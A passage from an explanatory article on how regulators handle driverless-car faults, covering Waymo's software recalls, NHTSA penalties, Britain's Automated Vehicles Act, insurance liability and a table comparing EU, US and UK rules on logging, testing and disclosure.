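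Recalling software is often different from recalling a part. Waymo had already updated every car when it filed the school-bus recall in December 2025. The recall mainly put the fault, its cause and the fix on the public record, which later allowed NHTSA to ask whether the fix had worked. Waymo has issued many recalls since. In November 2026 it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

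A recall can also lead a company to restrict its service. When Waymo found that its cars might drive into standing water on fast roads, it limited operation in bad weather while it worked on a remedy, according to a letter from NHTSA. But when NHTSA asked in November 2025 whether the company would suspend service in Austin during school travel hours, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported in December that it would not.

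The penalties give companies more reason to answer regulators' questions than to avoid traffic violations. Failing to answer NHTSA's request for information could have cost Waymo up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million, while the fine for illegally passing a school bus was $300. State governments could do more to deter violations because they decide who may drive. A Texas law passed in 2025, for example, requires operators of driverless vehicles to obtain a state authorisation, which officials can suspend if the vehicles endanger the public.

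Britain chose to authorise self-driving vehicles in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, they must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. Withholding safety information from the regulator or giving it false information can be a crime. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

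The Act also removes one moral crumple zone, because a person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, although they may have to take over when the car alerts them. If nobody is there to take over, a licensed operator is responsible for the journey. Official inspectors can investigate incidents to learn how to prevent them, but they don't assign blame.

An earlier British law, from 2018, deals with compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove a defect in the software. The insurer and the manufacturer, which have engineers and lawyers, can dispute that after the victim has been paid.

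| Rules | What companies must record | Who tests the system | What companies must disclose | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive, from 9 December 2026 | Nothing directly, but missing evidence can count against them | Nobody | Relevant evidence, to the injured person, if a court orders it | The manufacturer, without proof of fault |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | Automatic logs of events | The provider, and for some products an independent body | Instructions to users, documents and serious incidents to authorities | Not covered, though authorities can fine companies |
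| EU Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Data on software safety decisions, and software versions | An independent body, for self-evolving safety functions | Technical documents, to authorities on request | Not covered |
| European aviation proposals, not yet binding | Data for monitoring and accident investigation | The developer, with checks by the authority | Evidence for approval, and explanations suited to each user | Not covered |
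| US federal vehicle law, in force | Information needed for crash and defect reports | The manufacturer | Serious crashes, defects and answers to NHTSA's questions | The manufacturer pays for the repair, and victims sue under state law |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act, expected in full in late 2027 | Data that regulations will specify | The company, with government assessment before authorisation | Safety information, to the regulator and inspectors | The insurer first, who can then claim from the manufacturer |

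None of these laws requires a complete explanation of a learned policy before it can be used. They mostly require evidence of what the system did and how its maker tested it. For the Austin incidents, a requirement to report near misses would have been more useful than a stricter duty to explain. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't have to appear in the US crash reports, so these violations became known through a news report in Atlanta and the cameras on Austin's buses. Just as many violations could have gone unnoticed in a city without such cameras.
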